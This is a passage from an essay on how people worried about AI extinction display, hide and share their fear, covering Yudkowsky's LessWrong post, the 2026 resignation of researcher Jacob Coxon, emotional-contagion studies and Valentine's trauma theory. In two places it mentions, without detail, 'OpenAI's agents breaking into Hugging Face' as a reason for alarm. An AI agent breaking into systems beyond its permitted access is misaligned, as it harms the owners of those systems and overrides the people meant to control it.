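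2. Anyone who really believed that would be terrified.
3. Anyone who was terrified would look terrified.
4. You don't look terrified.
5. So you don't really believe it.

The opening premise is false of many of the people it is aimed at. Someone with a p(doom) of 10 per cent may be about as frightened as a patient whose operation carries that risk. The patient is quite frightened on the day, but would not stay that frightened for ten years.

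The weakest step in the argument is the move from belief to terror. People fear an immediate threat much more than one that is years away, however large. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post thought that staying calm was just what people do, pointing to LessWrong users with a high p(doom) and to ordinary people who say that AI might kill us all tomorrow and then get on with their day. Another suggested asking journalists how they cope with knowing that they and everyone they have ever cared about will be dead in a hundred years or so. Nearly everybody believes this, and few look terrified. Extinction would be much worse, but the example still contradicts the premise that people can't hold a dreadful belief calmly.

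Terrified people also don't always look it, because they may be surface acting or busy dealing with the problem. One commenter compared reading about a missing child in the news with losing one's own. Reading the news, they could imagine saying how terrible it was and that they were crying just thinking of the parents. If the child were theirs, they would work out where he was last seen and call the police. They thought people sometimes display distress to show that something matters to them, and that this is most useful when they don't have to solve the problem themselves.

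Some critics look for drastic action, rather than fear, as a sign of worry. A commenter put their case to Yudkowsky by asking why a man convinced that the barbarians had arrived wasn't picking up a sword. The commenter suspected the answer was that a sword would do no good and that the man would lose his soul by using one, and urged Yudkowsky to tell journalists so. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't put it so simply, because if he said that violence wouldn't work, hostile listeners would attack him for not saying first that it was wrong and illegal.

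Visible calm is weak evidence that someone who predicts a catastrophe is pretending to believe in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 per cent of people who truly expect a catastrophe look frightened when they talk about it, and 2 per cent of those who are pretending do. A listener who thinks a speaker is equally likely to be sincere or pretending should lower the chance of sincerity from 50 per cent to about 42 per cent if the speaker looks calm (0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.98)), and raise it to about 94 per cent if the speaker looks frightened. This explains why a frightened face is so persuasive and why a person who wanted to deceive would learn to fake one.

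Pension contributions seem to be better evidence, because people who stop them give up retirement income, but they only test high estimates of risk. At a steady 10 per cent risk of extinction per decade, humanity has about a 73 per cent chance of surviving for 30 years (0.9³ ≈ 0.73), so a worried 35-year-old would still be wise to save. Continued contributions are harder to reconcile with a claim to be 95 per cent sure of extinction within ten years, though the payments may be automatic, or the person's spouse may disagree.

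### Looking calm

Journalists sometimes ask Yudkowsky how he is coping with the end of the world. He usually answers that he has a great distaste for drama and remembers that it's not about him. He gave a longer answer in December 2025 at the Bay Area's Secular Solstice, a winter gathering popular with rationalists, and in a LessWrong post. Raymond Arnold, a fellow rationalist, had asked him for it, but Yudkowsky warned repeatedly that he didn't expect it to help anyone.

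Yudkowsky described three methods for staying sane. One draws on his being a novelist of sorts. He considers the character who goes mad as the world ends a cliché, which he wouldn't write and refuses to be. Another is to avoid making himself the subject of the story. Years before modern AI, he met someone who believed they were about to build human-level AI. After talking to him, the person began agonising over having nearly destroyed the world. Yudkowsky rolled his eyes because he thought the person had found a new way to be the centre of events. He had himself spent his teenage years trying to speed up self-improving AI. He says he reviewed the mistake and changed his policies, but saw no reason to make a great show of regret.

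The last method is simply to decide to stay sane, which he explains by describing how he gets out of bed. He pictures himself getting up in a few seconds and lets the picture turn into movement. It feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan he can edit. Likewise, he refuses to keep a picture of himself falling apart when the news gets worse. He thinks people who keep telling themselves that a breakdown would be natural are likely to have one. He makes exceptions for pain, which hurts whether or not he expects it to, and for illnesses that medication can treat.

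Yudkowsky claims to change the reaction and not just hide it, which is closer to Hochschild's deep acting than to surface acting. But an actor may come to believe in the part, while Yudkowsky won't let himself believe anything because it would be useful, a difference he cares about a great deal. When a reader suggested expecting to stay sane because this was the most constructive attitude, he called that "Exactly as insane" and said that beliefs are for being true.

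Yudkowsky's post was also about what the community should admire. One commenter thought that in some circles people get a warm sense of belonging from going mad together, so it could help if a leader or a friend strongly recommended staying sane. They read Yudkowsky as telling people not to treat their neighbours' panic as permission or an obligation to panic. Arnold, who had noticed himself becoming melodramatic about extinction, said it was useful to hear that he could choose not to.

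Kaj Sotala, a long-standing LessWrong user, objected that the difficulty was knowing what a reasonable response was, rather than avoiding wild behaviour. Somebody whose life had meaning because the world would outlast them might no longer know, and being told what not to do wouldn't help. Yudkowsky offered a base plan: "Stay still, die quietly." He said this was already better than going crazy, and that anyone who thought of an improvement could substitute it. Another reader replied that sanity is a much higher bar than not flailing around, and suspected that Yudkowsky's contempt for journalists was a way of keeping uncomfortable information out. The reader argued that a reporter who asks how he copes may want to learn from him, and that a dismissive answer wastes the opportunity. Yudkowsky said he could usually tell which reporters had become worried themselves and which were treating the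 interview like a visit to a zoo.

Others defended showing emotion. One argued that pathos works and that people relate more easily to emotional characters, so looking a little insane could be more effective. A similar dispute concerned Oppenheimer. Yudkowsky had sided with President Truman, who was disgusted when Oppenheimer told him that he felt he had blood on his hands. But one reader looked up the history, found that Truman had apparently reacted to that single sentence, and thought the sentence was an appropriate expression of remorse. Others recommended the historian Alex Wellerstein, who argues that Truman may not have understood that Hiroshima was a city. If so, Truman's composure was partly due to ignorance, and a little more visible distress around him might have been useful.

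The objection most relevant to coping came from a reader who had no plans to go insane but was "pretty anxious about everyone dying". They had once had trouble sleeping and hadn't realised why until their girlfriend pointed out that they were reading *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, in bed. They stopped, and slept fine. They said that the cause wasn't drama and that nothing in Yudkowsky's post helped with it. Yudkowsky had been addressing people who stop meeting even their own low standards of sanity, and he told another reader that he would have answered differently if asked how to feel less awful. He mentioned being more willing to spend money, and starting a relationship on the assumption that they might all be dead soon, which led him to have more fun and worry less about preserving it.

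Climate scientists have faced a similar expectation for longer. For *Keeping the Heart a Long Way from the Brain*, Lesley Head and Theresa Harada (2017) interviewed a group of them in Australia. The scientists coped by stressing that science is dispassionate, suppressing painful feelings, joking, and switching off from work. Climate denial was a major source of strain, and it also gave them a reason for restraint, since opponents could use any sign of emotion to question their objectivity. Climate scientists can point to measurements from an established science, while people who predict extinction from AI are asking for more trust on less widely agreed evidence and may have even more to lose by sounding upset. The interviews can't show how common these habits are or how they affect people's health.

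### Looking for the right amount

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, tried to combine alarm and composure in "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", an October 2025 essay based on a talk in Berkeley. He compared people facing AI to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but with AI, Clark said, people turn on the light and find that the creatures are real. He called himself a technological optimist who was also deeply afraid, and wanted people in the industry to admit both.

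Clark couldn't say how much fear is "appropriate". Unlike p(doom), fear has no agreed unit, so speakers tend to see their own level as the appropriate one. Opponents also didn't accept that the fear was sincere. Sacks, the official who had declared the doomers wrong that August, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it hoped to scare governments into writing rules that suited it.

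Soares had taken a different approach that June in "A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger", urging people to say what they actually believed about the danger, loudly and often, even if they worked in policy, where many soften it. He mainly argued that listeners notice how a speaker seems to regard a belief. If the speaker mentions extinction apologetically, they learn that it is a shameful thing to think, and they find it easier to take seriously when the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious problem.

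Soares's advice avoids the question of how frightened to look, because a person can be steadfast while feeling terror or nothing at all. It also suits Yudkowsky's distaste for drama. But Soares relied largely on his own experience of conversations, and people who had reacted badly might not have told him. Listeners also can't tell from steadiness whether a belief is true, since cranks are steadfast too.

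### What happened in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself and of gambling with people's lives. According to TheWrap (2026), he said that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first.

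He also denied that the talk of extinction was a marketing stunt. If anything, he wrote, many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but he heard the same colleagues express fear in private. A few days later he told the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg that staff were "genuinely frightened", according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026).

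If Coxon was right, these colleagues were surface acting. But he didn't name them, and people often phrase the same opinion differently for a reporter than for a friend without hiding any emotion. He had also just left in protest, and frightened colleagues may have been more likely to confide in someone who shared their worries. His account can't show how many people at either company felt this way.

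Two current employees then publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote, "Jacob is correct here—we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at over 10 per cent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best and that present models posed little risk, but said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems too capable for people to check directly, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were generally more concerned. He said many staff desperately wanted to slow down, and that companies carried on because of commercial incentives and the race with less responsible rivals.

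Hubinger and Marks mostly confirmed a belief, whereas Coxon had also described a feeling. The word "concerned" can refer to either. The exclamation mark is almost the only sign of emotion in Hubinger's message, and readers couldn't tell from it whether he was afraid, exasperated that people were surprised, or relieved to say it.

Hubinger's remarks seemed too casual to one publication and too alarming to another. Hubinger had spoken plainly and without drama, much as Soares recommends, but an editor at The New Republic took this for nonchalance. *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could "Kill All Humans"* was plain reporting, but it had the single word "Fun!" beneath the headline, mocking the mismatch between extinction and the cheerful way it had been mentioned. Meanwhile, in the L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), a sceptical columnist blamed Coxon's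 and Hubinger's posts for a "full-blown panic".

Coxon's posts reached far more people than the usual warnings about AI. Emily Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, counted over 150 million views within two days. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, attributed part of this reach to his "authoritative confidence" and Hubinger's quick agreement, which fits Soares's theory that conviction spreads from person to person. But she thought he was more likely to create anxiety than change. He had no documents, named no project that anyone could shut down, and proposed no law. An arts reporter in her group chat asked her what to do about the impending apocalypse, and Forlini thought everybody should be asking that question. Another journalist, Taylor Lorenz, accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear".

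These critics had a point, since a warning that frightens people without giving them anything to do leaves them worse off, at least for a while. Coxon seemed to accept some of this. He wrote later that month that he needed to "work on" explaining how AI would end humanity, but that specific scenarios were very difficult to convey, according to Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*. Forlini was asking for two separate things, though, because documents that could show whether a company had been negligent couldn't settle whether a future system would kill anyone. Marks did point readers to something specific, a letter in which more than 1,000 research staff at leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

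Other critics suggested that the fear was marketing. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) called it "criti-hype", in which people in the industry promote a technology by exaggerating its dangers. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who has advised the UN on AI, told the BBC that she was shocked by the posts but that some of it might be marketing, since both companies were preparing to go public. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told Gulf News that doomsday arguments were science fiction and useful to the companies for recruiting a certain type of person.

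The marketing theory explains some things well. A product that could destroy the world must be powerful, and investors may pay more attention to that than to the warning. The theory explains Coxon's statements less well, since he had left and was accusing his former employers of recklessness. The Swedish business site Dagens PS, in *Anthropic-chefen*, took Hall's objection seriously but found Hubinger hard to dismiss as a marketer, because his job was to solve the problem and he was admitting that his company hadn't. The site reported that Anthropic declined to comment on its employees' posts. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes the company's general response, that its models had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". This was the sensible public tone Coxon had described, as one would expect from a company about to sell shares.

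The columnist Parmy Olson argued in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* that Anthropic clung to its reputation for safety while building ever more powerful systems that it admitted could kill a lot of people. This is a better challenge than asking why its researchers don't look terrified, because it concerns what they do, but it doesn't prove them insincere. Somebody who believes that a less careful rival will build the technology anyway can be frightened and keep working, as Marks said of his colleagues, although the belief is convenient for anyone with a salary and shares to protect.

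### What it costs to follow the rules

People who feel they must look worried can end up more worried. A LessWrong user commenting on Yudkowsky's post described a kind and selfless woman who seemed to exaggerate her reactions to every small mishap, as though staying calm would prove that she didn't care. The user didn't think she did it consciously, but said she now made herself physically ill with stress over other people's problems. This example doesn't involve AI and rests on an acquaintance's interpretation, but Salamon's cocoa drinker reasons in the same way. Deliberately picturing the end of the world to check one's sincerity seems risky for anyone prone to anxiety.

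People who exaggerate their worry also lose credibility. Someone who keeps giving shorter timelines than their friends will eventually name a date that passes uneventfully, and critics will remember it, as they did when GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. By then, the person may have given up savings, a degree or a relationship because of a forecast shaped partly by social pressure.

The best evidence on how hiding fear affects people comes from ordinary workplaces. Ute Hülsheger and Anna Schewe (2011), in *On the Costs and Benefits of Emotional Labor*, combined 95 studies and found that people tended to have worse well-being if they did more surface acting (displaying emotions they didn't feel) or felt a wider gap between their emotions and the ones their job called for. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.48, so each measure accounted for roughly 15 to 23 per cent of the variation in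 well-being. Deep acting (trying to feel the emotions they displayed) had only a weak association with poor well-being. The causation could run either way, since exhausted people may find it harder to feel what they display. Much of this research covers service workers who perform for customers all day. An AI executive who gives a few interviews a month is probably under less strain than a flight attendant, unless they also perform for their staff.

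If those findings carry over, Yudkowsky's method should be easier on people than hiding their fear, provided they can do it. He doubted that most could. Someone who tries and fails may fall back on hiding the fear and also feel that they lack a skill. Yudkowsky said he called sanity a "skill issue" to give hope that the problem was solvable, not to make anyone feel bad, but a reader in the middle of a panic may not take it that way.

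Hiding fear also misleads other people. If everyone at a company sounds calm in meetings, each frightened employee may conclude that they are the only one, and a manager who hears no alarm has less reason to slow down. Coxon learned from private conversations that others were afraid too, but a new recruit wouldn't have had those conversations.

Appearing calm can also keep help away, because others don't know to offer it. When the reader who had lost sleep over *The Precipice* wrote under Yudkowsky's post that they were anxious, a doctoral student in clinical psychology who had gone through a similar period offered to talk and share materials. Another reader asked for the recommendations to be made public, and the student posted a list of exercises and therapies that don't depend on the worry being exaggerated.

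## Does fear spread at hubs, events and online?

People who show more or less fear than they feel affect those watching them. At a hub, these effects could add up until everyone is more frightened than they would have been alone. Some members of AI safety communities believe this has happened to them. This is plausible, but a group can become just as frightened for other reasons, and most of the evidence people cite fits several explanations.

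### A picnic between two AI companies

In October 2026 the American radio programme Marketplace reported on a Sunday picnic in a park on San Francisco Bay. Dony Christie, who organises events for people in AI safety, chose the park because it lies between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. He hoped people from the two companies would meet there and "work out a deal". A couple of dozen people from startups, big technology companies, research nonprofits and activist groups came during the afternoon to discuss calls to slow AI down.

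The people the reporter spoke to disagreed about what to do. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches how AI agents work together, said that safety was an engineering problem and that better cybersecurity would go a long way. Elliot Callender, who had spent more than a month demonstrating outside OpenAI, strongly disagreed and wanted a complete stop to advanced AI development. Matthew Khoriaty wanted heavy regulation and thought AI companies should be treated like people who keep dangerous animals. But the reporter heard the same urgency from everyone. Khoriaty had turned down a job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year for an AI safety fellowship at a third of the pay, and Gunasekaran was questioning her plans for a PhD.

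Callender said he now walks onto a crossing while cars are still coming, because saving ten seconds is worth a one in 100 million chance of being hit, and that it wouldn't be if he had a lot more time left. A one in 100 million chance of losing a billion seconds of life, or about 32 years, is an average loss of ten seconds. On his figures, then, crossing makes sense for someone who expects to live five more years but not for someone who expects to live more than 32. The real risk of stepping in front of moving traffic is probably higher than he assumes.

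A reporter who meets people once, when they are already worried, can't tell whether their urgency spread from person to person or had other causes. The event listing had invited people who wanted to talk about slowing AI down. Christie had worried about extinction for a long time, and Callender had already decided to spend the rest of his life on the problem. The guests had presumably all followed the news that summer about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face.

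### Four reasons for a shared fear

Suppose a survey found that everyone working on AI risk in Berkeley was very frightened. They might be picking up each other's moods (emotional contagion). Frightened people might be more likely to move to Berkeley, and calm people more likely to leave (selection). Everyone might have read the same alarming news and reacted to it separately (shared evidence). Or they might have copied their estimates of the danger from a few trusted colleagues and become frightened because of those estimates (copied beliefs).

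Someone can catch fear from a housemate whose forecast they reject, because emotional contagion doesn't require copying the other person's judgement. Each explanation predicts something the others don't.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Contagion | A person's fear rises and falls with that of the people around them, even while their forecast stays the same, and eases when they go away |
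| Selection | Newcomers are as frightened in their first week as people who have lived there for years |
| Shared evidence | Equally well-informed people who live alone elsewhere become frightened at the same time and by about as much |
| Copied beliefs | People's p(doom) moves soon after a respected colleague's does, they struggle to give reasons for it, and they keep it after moving away |

Several of these are probably true at once. The clearest sign that people were responding to shared evidence is that the mood eased in 2025 after GPT-5 disappointed people, since a public event like that reaches Appalachia as quickly as Berkeley. Daniel Kokotajlo of "AI 2027" said in a discussion that summer that it had been "really nice, psychologically" to see his timelines lengthen again, which they had not done between 2020 and 2024. His mood seems to have followed his own forecast. Someone who had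 adopted Kokotajlo's forecast could feel the same relief, but it would come from a copied belief.

### What researchers have measured

The psychologists Elaine Hatfield, John Cacioppo and Richard Rapson gave the standard account of emotional contagion in the early 1990s. They thought that people automatically copy the expressions, voices, postures and movements of whoever they are with "and, consequently, ... converge emotionally". Someone talking to an anxious friend begins to frown and speak faster, and this makes them a little anxious too, because people partly read their own feelings from their faces and bodies. *Inter-City Emotional Synchrony Is Conditional on Mobility Patterns* also describes social appraisal, in which a person judges an event partly by how others seem to judge it. If a colleague reads a headline and goes pale, the news seems worse. In such cases, contagion and copying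 a belief are hard to tell apart.

People on LessWrong can't see each other's faces or hear each other's voices as they would at a picnic. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether emotions also spread through text, using 689,003 Facebook users. For one week in January 2012, they randomly removed some posts containing positive words from some people's News Feeds and some posts containing negative words from others'. Each group had its own control group. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite.

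The largest difference was about 0.02 standard deviations. A random person from the altered group would differ in the expected direction from a random person in its control group about 50.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. As Pew Research Center (2014) pointed out, even tiny differences pass the usual tests of significance in a sample this large. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 40,000 people in each of two groups, which is surely more than work on AI risk worldwide. But living with frightened people is a much stronger exposure than reading a lightly edited News Feed, so contagion at a hub could be far larger.

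The experiment also measured words, which may differ from feelings. Someone whose friends are all having a bad week may hold back a cheerful update out of tact, following a feeling rule, and still be as happy as ever.

The experiment caused an outcry. Bit by Bit (*6.2.1 Emotional Contagion*) describes two main complaints, that participants had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms of service and that the study had received no meaningful outside ethical review. The journal published a rare "editorial expression of concern". The criticism may have encouraged Facebook to set up a review process, but some people argue that companies simply stopped talking about such experiments. An experiment that showed gloomier posts to a random half of LessWrong's readers would face the same objections, with better reason, since some of those readers are already in distress.

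*Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used the weather to study how emotions spread on Facebook without altering anybody's feed. Rain makes people's posts gloomier, and data from millions of users showed that it also affected the posts of their friends in other cities where it wasn't raining. For each person the rain affected directly, it changed the posts of about one or two others. Shared circumstances can't explain this because the friends had no rain, and selection can't because they hadn't chosen their friends by that day's weather. A similar test is possible for AI safety. If LessWrong users in London wrote more bleakly about AI after a wet week in Berkeley, evidence about AI would be an unlikely explanation.

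Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, followed a random sample of Twitter users for a week in September 2014. Before posting something negative, people had seen about 4 per cent more negative content than a baseline model predicted, and before posting something positive, they had seen a similar excess of positive content. This is weaker evidence than the rainfall study, because people on Twitter choose whom to follow and often react to the same news.

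### When contagion raises the average

A small model, with invented numbers, shows when catching each other's moods would make a whole group more frightened. Let *m* be a person's fear on a scale from 0 to 10, and *s* the fear they would feel if they judged the situation alone. They take a share *a* of their mood from the fear that others display, and those others display *k* times the fear they actually feel. If everybody in the group is alike, then

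m = (1 − a)s + a·k·m, which gives m = (1 − a)s ÷ (1 − a·k).

Suppose that each person alone would feel 4, and that people take half their mood from others (*a* = 0.5).

| How people display fear | k | Where the group settles |
|---|---|---|
| They understate it by a fifth | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| They show what they feel | 1 | 4 |
| They exaggerate it by a fifth | 1.2 | 5 |

With exaggeration, everyone starts at 4 but displays 4.8. Each person's new level is half their starting 4 and half the displayed 4.8, which gives 4.4. They then display 5.28, which raises the level to 4.64. The increases get smaller as the group approaches 5. If people took 80 per cent of their mood from others and exaggerated by a quarter, *a·k* would equal 1 and their fear would keep rising to the top of the scale.

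When people show what they feel, contagion makes their feelings more alike without changing the group's average. In a group whose fear averages 4, someone who would feel 2 alone ends up at 3, and someone who would feel 6 ends up at 5. So finding that people at a hub are equally afraid would not show that the hub had made them more afraid.

Average fear can also rise without anyone exaggerating, if frightened people talk more. Suppose half the group would feel 2 alone and half would feel 6, and the frightened half post three times as often. The posts then average 5, although the group's true average is 4. If everyone moves halfway towards the average they read, the calm half settle at 3.5 and the frightened half at 5.5, which averages 4.5. This seems likely on a forum, where people with nothing alarming to report have less reason to write. In an office like the one Jacob Coxon described, where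 people sound calm in meetings and confess their fears in private, staff would end up calmer than if each had judged alone.

### Parties, offices and threads

Michael Smith, known as Valentine, joined the rationalists in 2011 and mostly left the scene in late 2018. He co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on clear thinking. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, posted on LessWrong in June 2025, he recalls that in the 2010s it was "extremely normal" for conversations at rationalist parties to drift towards horrors. People discussed infinite torture and Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes those who knew it might exist and didn't help build it. They also discussed Boltzmann brains, hypothetical minds that form by chance out of random particles, complete with false memories. Valentine thinks most of these topics were irrelevant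 at best. If he remembers correctly, some of the appetite for frightening ideas predates the rapid progress in AI, so recent news can't fully explain it.

The journalist Kevin Roose wrote in July 2023 that "dread was a dominant theme" of his conversations at Anthropic, though not all of them were about extinction. He compared himself to a food writer who visits a new restaurant and finds that the kitchen staff want to talk about food poisoning. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, so the company probably attracted worried people from the start. Its staff also see models before the public does, which could give them a shared reason for concern. Fear may also have spread from one employee to another, but Roose's description would fit just as well if it had not.

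Online, the spread of fear seems to depend a good deal on which forecasts get attention. Commenters under Valentine's 2025 post pointed out that "AI 2027" had its own website with elaborate animations, and that someone had made a YouTube video about it. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong said that most people he knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. He agreed that coverage was biased towards earlier dates but thought this was partly justified, because a danger that may arrive soon requires action soon. Another commenter replied that short forecasts spread for reasons that have little to do with strategy, so readers should correct for that before deciding how much extra attention the early dates deserve.

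Habryka's dates surprised Valentine, who said that almost everything he heard was about human-level AI arriving in the next few years. Although he had known these people for 14 years, he had mistaken the most prominent forecasts for the typical ones. AE Studio similarly found that alignment researchers had overestimated their colleagues' urgency.

In the same thread, one person's words lowered another's spirits. A reader asked Habryka how long a timeline could be and still count as short, and therefore as a situation in which people might as well grieve. He answered "About 15 years". Another reader found it disheartening that there would be nothing to do but grieve even if people had until 2040. But Habryka had answered only the first half of the question. He explained in an edit that he thought timelines under five years looked very hard and that there was "lots of hope" between five and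 15. The second reader was reacting to a mistaken idea of what Habryka believed about humanity's chances, and nothing suggests that Habryka's mood had anything to do with it.

### Valentine's diagnosis

Valentine believes that much of the terror about AI in these communities comes from old pain rather than from AI itself. He first argued this in a late 2022 LessWrong post, "Here's the exit", which addresses readers as people stuck in a game or an addiction. In his account, a person whose pain feels intolerable distracts themselves by thinking very hard about the end of the world. The thinking keeps the body's emergency responses running, so the danger feels urgent and the person thinks harder still. The pain remains, as it does when an alcoholic drinks to forget, so the person has to keep going. Their alarm also alarms other people, who become caught up in the same way.

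He was describing his own experience. His worst period was in 2015 and 2016, when everything felt "epic" and even how CFAR dealt with rubbish at its workshops seemed connected to humanity's survival. At other times he despaired. He writes that he had to break down before he could stop, and that this brought him close to severe depression and suicide. To get out, he recommends pausing whenever thoughts about AI return and noticing one's feet, breathing and other bodily sensations, kindly and in small amounts. He insists that the danger may be real and that the arguments for it may be "perfectly correct", but says that people who use the arguments as a distraction can't judge them clearly or help solve the problem.

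In the 2025 post he explains the social side more fully. He imagines people who were hurt in infancy, before they had words or a sense of time, so their pain colours how the whole world looks to them. They can only cry by describing the world as horrifying. When they meet others like themselves who agree that it is, they feel heard but not comforted, so they cry louder. He compares the result to a Shepard tone, an illusion in which a looping sound seems to rise for ever. He says he isn't attached to the details and isn't sure this is happening on LessWrong.

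He also argues, separately from his point about infancy, that frightening people into action makes sense if they are trapped in a burning house. If the house is sinking into quicksand over several decades, they will end up with the same problem and be exhausted as well. He therefore proposed that if the situation still felt much the same in January 2028 as it did in June 2025, people should stop and consider that their feelings needed attention more urgently than AI strategy did. He called this a collective "stop loss order", after the instruction investors give a broker to sell a share if its price falls to a certain level.

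### What his critics said

The most common complaint about "Here's the exit" was that Valentine had generalised from his own mind to everyone's. He wrote that you have to live in an illusion to be terrified by the end of the world. One commenter said the post would have been valuable if it had claimed only that some people's fear of AI comes from pain that has other causes, and had offered them ways to check. Several readers recognised themselves in the post, but several others, including some who thought extinction likely, did not. Valentine told one critic that he meant people with the pattern he had described, which is easier to defend than what the post says.

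One reader posted a poll in the comments asking whether what Valentine described matched people's own experience. The poll could reach only people who still read LessWrong and had got through a long, provocative post. It also couldn't show where their fear had come from, since someone might recognise the feeling Valentine described but be wrong about its cause.

Other critics thought Valentine's theory was impossible to refute. In the 2022 post he tells readers that their need to hear about the real AI problem comes from the addiction, so an objection counts as a symptom. One commenter said the same argument would work on a Red Sox fan. Another compared the method to brainwashing, which treats a person's anger as proof that the speaker is right. By 2025 Valentine admitted that it would be hard to prove him wrong, and said that anyone who was quite sure of their view of AI could reasonably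 ignore him.

But a commenter on the 2025 post thought people could test the theory straight away. The commenter argued that forecasting when AI will arrive is gripping but matters less to strategy than its popularity suggests, while studying the inner workings of neural networks matters more and stirs fewer feelings. Valentine's theory would gain support if people's attention followed the drama and lose it if attention followed usefulness. The commenter guessed on this basis that there were two clusters of people and that the emotional one was the majority. The test is hard to apply because people disagree about what is useful. Forecasts matter a great deal, for example, to someone deciding whether to start a PhD. Even if dramatic topics do attract too much attention, the cause might be ordinary fascination or the way social media works, and another commenter saw no reason to single out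 trauma.

The danger may also be real, which would explain the fear without any hidden source. Valentine's 2022 post says that if your emergency responses are running, and your survival doesn't depend on what you do within minutes, you aren't perceiving reality accurately. One reader imagined being locked in a room with a five-digit combination lock on the door and a few days to live before dying of thirst. Trying all 100,000 combinations at one a second would take nearly 28 hours. No single minute matters much, but the prisoner still needs to hurry. Another reader answered that a pounding heart prepares the body to fight or run, which doesn't help with turning a dial. That seems right about panic, but someone can still be worried, and in a hurry, without deceiving themselves.

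The choice of 2028 drew the most practical criticism. Habryka estimated that it made no sense under about 80 per cent of people's registered predictions, because most people didn't expect anything terrible by then. A commenter whose job involves testing language models said that their forecasts for the next few years were much the same whether AI ended in disaster or fizzled out. Another said that a quiet 2028 would be evidence of longer timelines but would reveal little about how dangerous superhuman AI would be when it came. One person agreed that fear was driving some strange behaviour but called Valentine's plan "exactly the wrong policy", because they thought people should relax now and sprint as the end got closer. Valentine conceded that he had assumed people were making predictions that events would soon test, and that this was mostly untrue.

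Later events have further complicated Valentine's test. It depended on the situation in 2028 feeling as it did in mid-2025, which already looks doubtful after the Hugging Face break-in and the arguments of September 2026. Outsiders can verify the break-in, so people can be alarmed by it without having any buried pain. But Valentine expected the signs to keep getting worse without the disaster arriving, and he could fit the break-in into that pattern too.

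### People who stepped back

If fear spreads by contact, it should ease in people who reduce the contact. Valentine left, but his case doesn't help much in testing this, because his distress had peaked two or three years earlier.

Others limited their exposure without leaving. One commenter kept their involvement with AI risk to an amount they found healthy, and kept some clients from outside the field as a link to ordinary life. They only skimmed "Here's the exit" because reading it made them feel awful and helpless, and they thought it encouraged people to distrust themselves, as the fear it criticised did. Another commenter had long used planning about AI risk to escape from other things. They had been afraid to stop because they felt socially secure largely through being the kind of person who did it. They managed it by finding security elsewhere and setting themselves strict rules. In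 this case, other people seem to have rewarded the worrying rather than passed on a mood.

A third reader had come to the community at a vulnerable time and suffered serious clinical distress that centred on its ideas. They said that rationalist culture had not caused the distress, but that some of its ideas could help set off a breakdown in someone already in agony. If people like this arrive at a hub already unwell, they would make it look more harmful than it is, though its ideas might still make them worse.

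Dread can also develop without any community. Between the ages of about five and ten, one commenter was overwhelmed by the thought that they, everyone they loved and eventually the universe would die. The adults they told tried to reassure them. "There was no gamemaster," they wrote. "I realized it all myself." Another feared nuclear war and environmental collapse for years, long before worrying about AI, and eventually traced the fear to not wanting to die. These stories support Valentine's idea that fear of the end of the world can have older roots, but they count against the idea that it needs a group to grow.

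### Has this happened before?

When Valentine's parents were young, people told them that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s and that a population collapse would destroy civilisation before the next century. So they responded to later fears, about the Y2K bug, climate change and the end of the Mayan calendar in 2012, with "Yep. This again." His father thought people were projecting their fear of death onto the world. Valentine isn't sure it is all about death, but suspects something similar is behind the fear of AI.

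Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes a similar case at more length. Nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming were each supposed to destroy civilisation, and many people now expect AI to do so. The article argues that demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds supply, and that the similar ways these ideas spread suggest a common pattern. But it accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately.

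The history Palladium gives fits badly with the father's theory. People have always known that they will die, but Palladium reports no popular fear of technology destroying civilisation during the Industrial Revolution. Intellectuals in the 19th century worried that coal would run out, but the public took almost no notice. The fear became widespread only after the First World War, when people had seen what machine guns and mass transport could do. This suggests that the fear came more from shared evidence than from a constant dread that people directed at technology. However, Palladium sees the same psychological effects in much older Christian movements that expected the Last Judgment.

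Failed predictions are also a biased sample, because nobody would be left to write about a prediction of extinction that came true. Some predictions may have failed because people acted on them. After the First World War, governments set up the League of Nations and signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warship building. Writers of the time were wrong that the next war would end civilisation, but those who expected bombers to attack whole cities were right.

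## Does shared talk of doom help people cope or deepen their despair?

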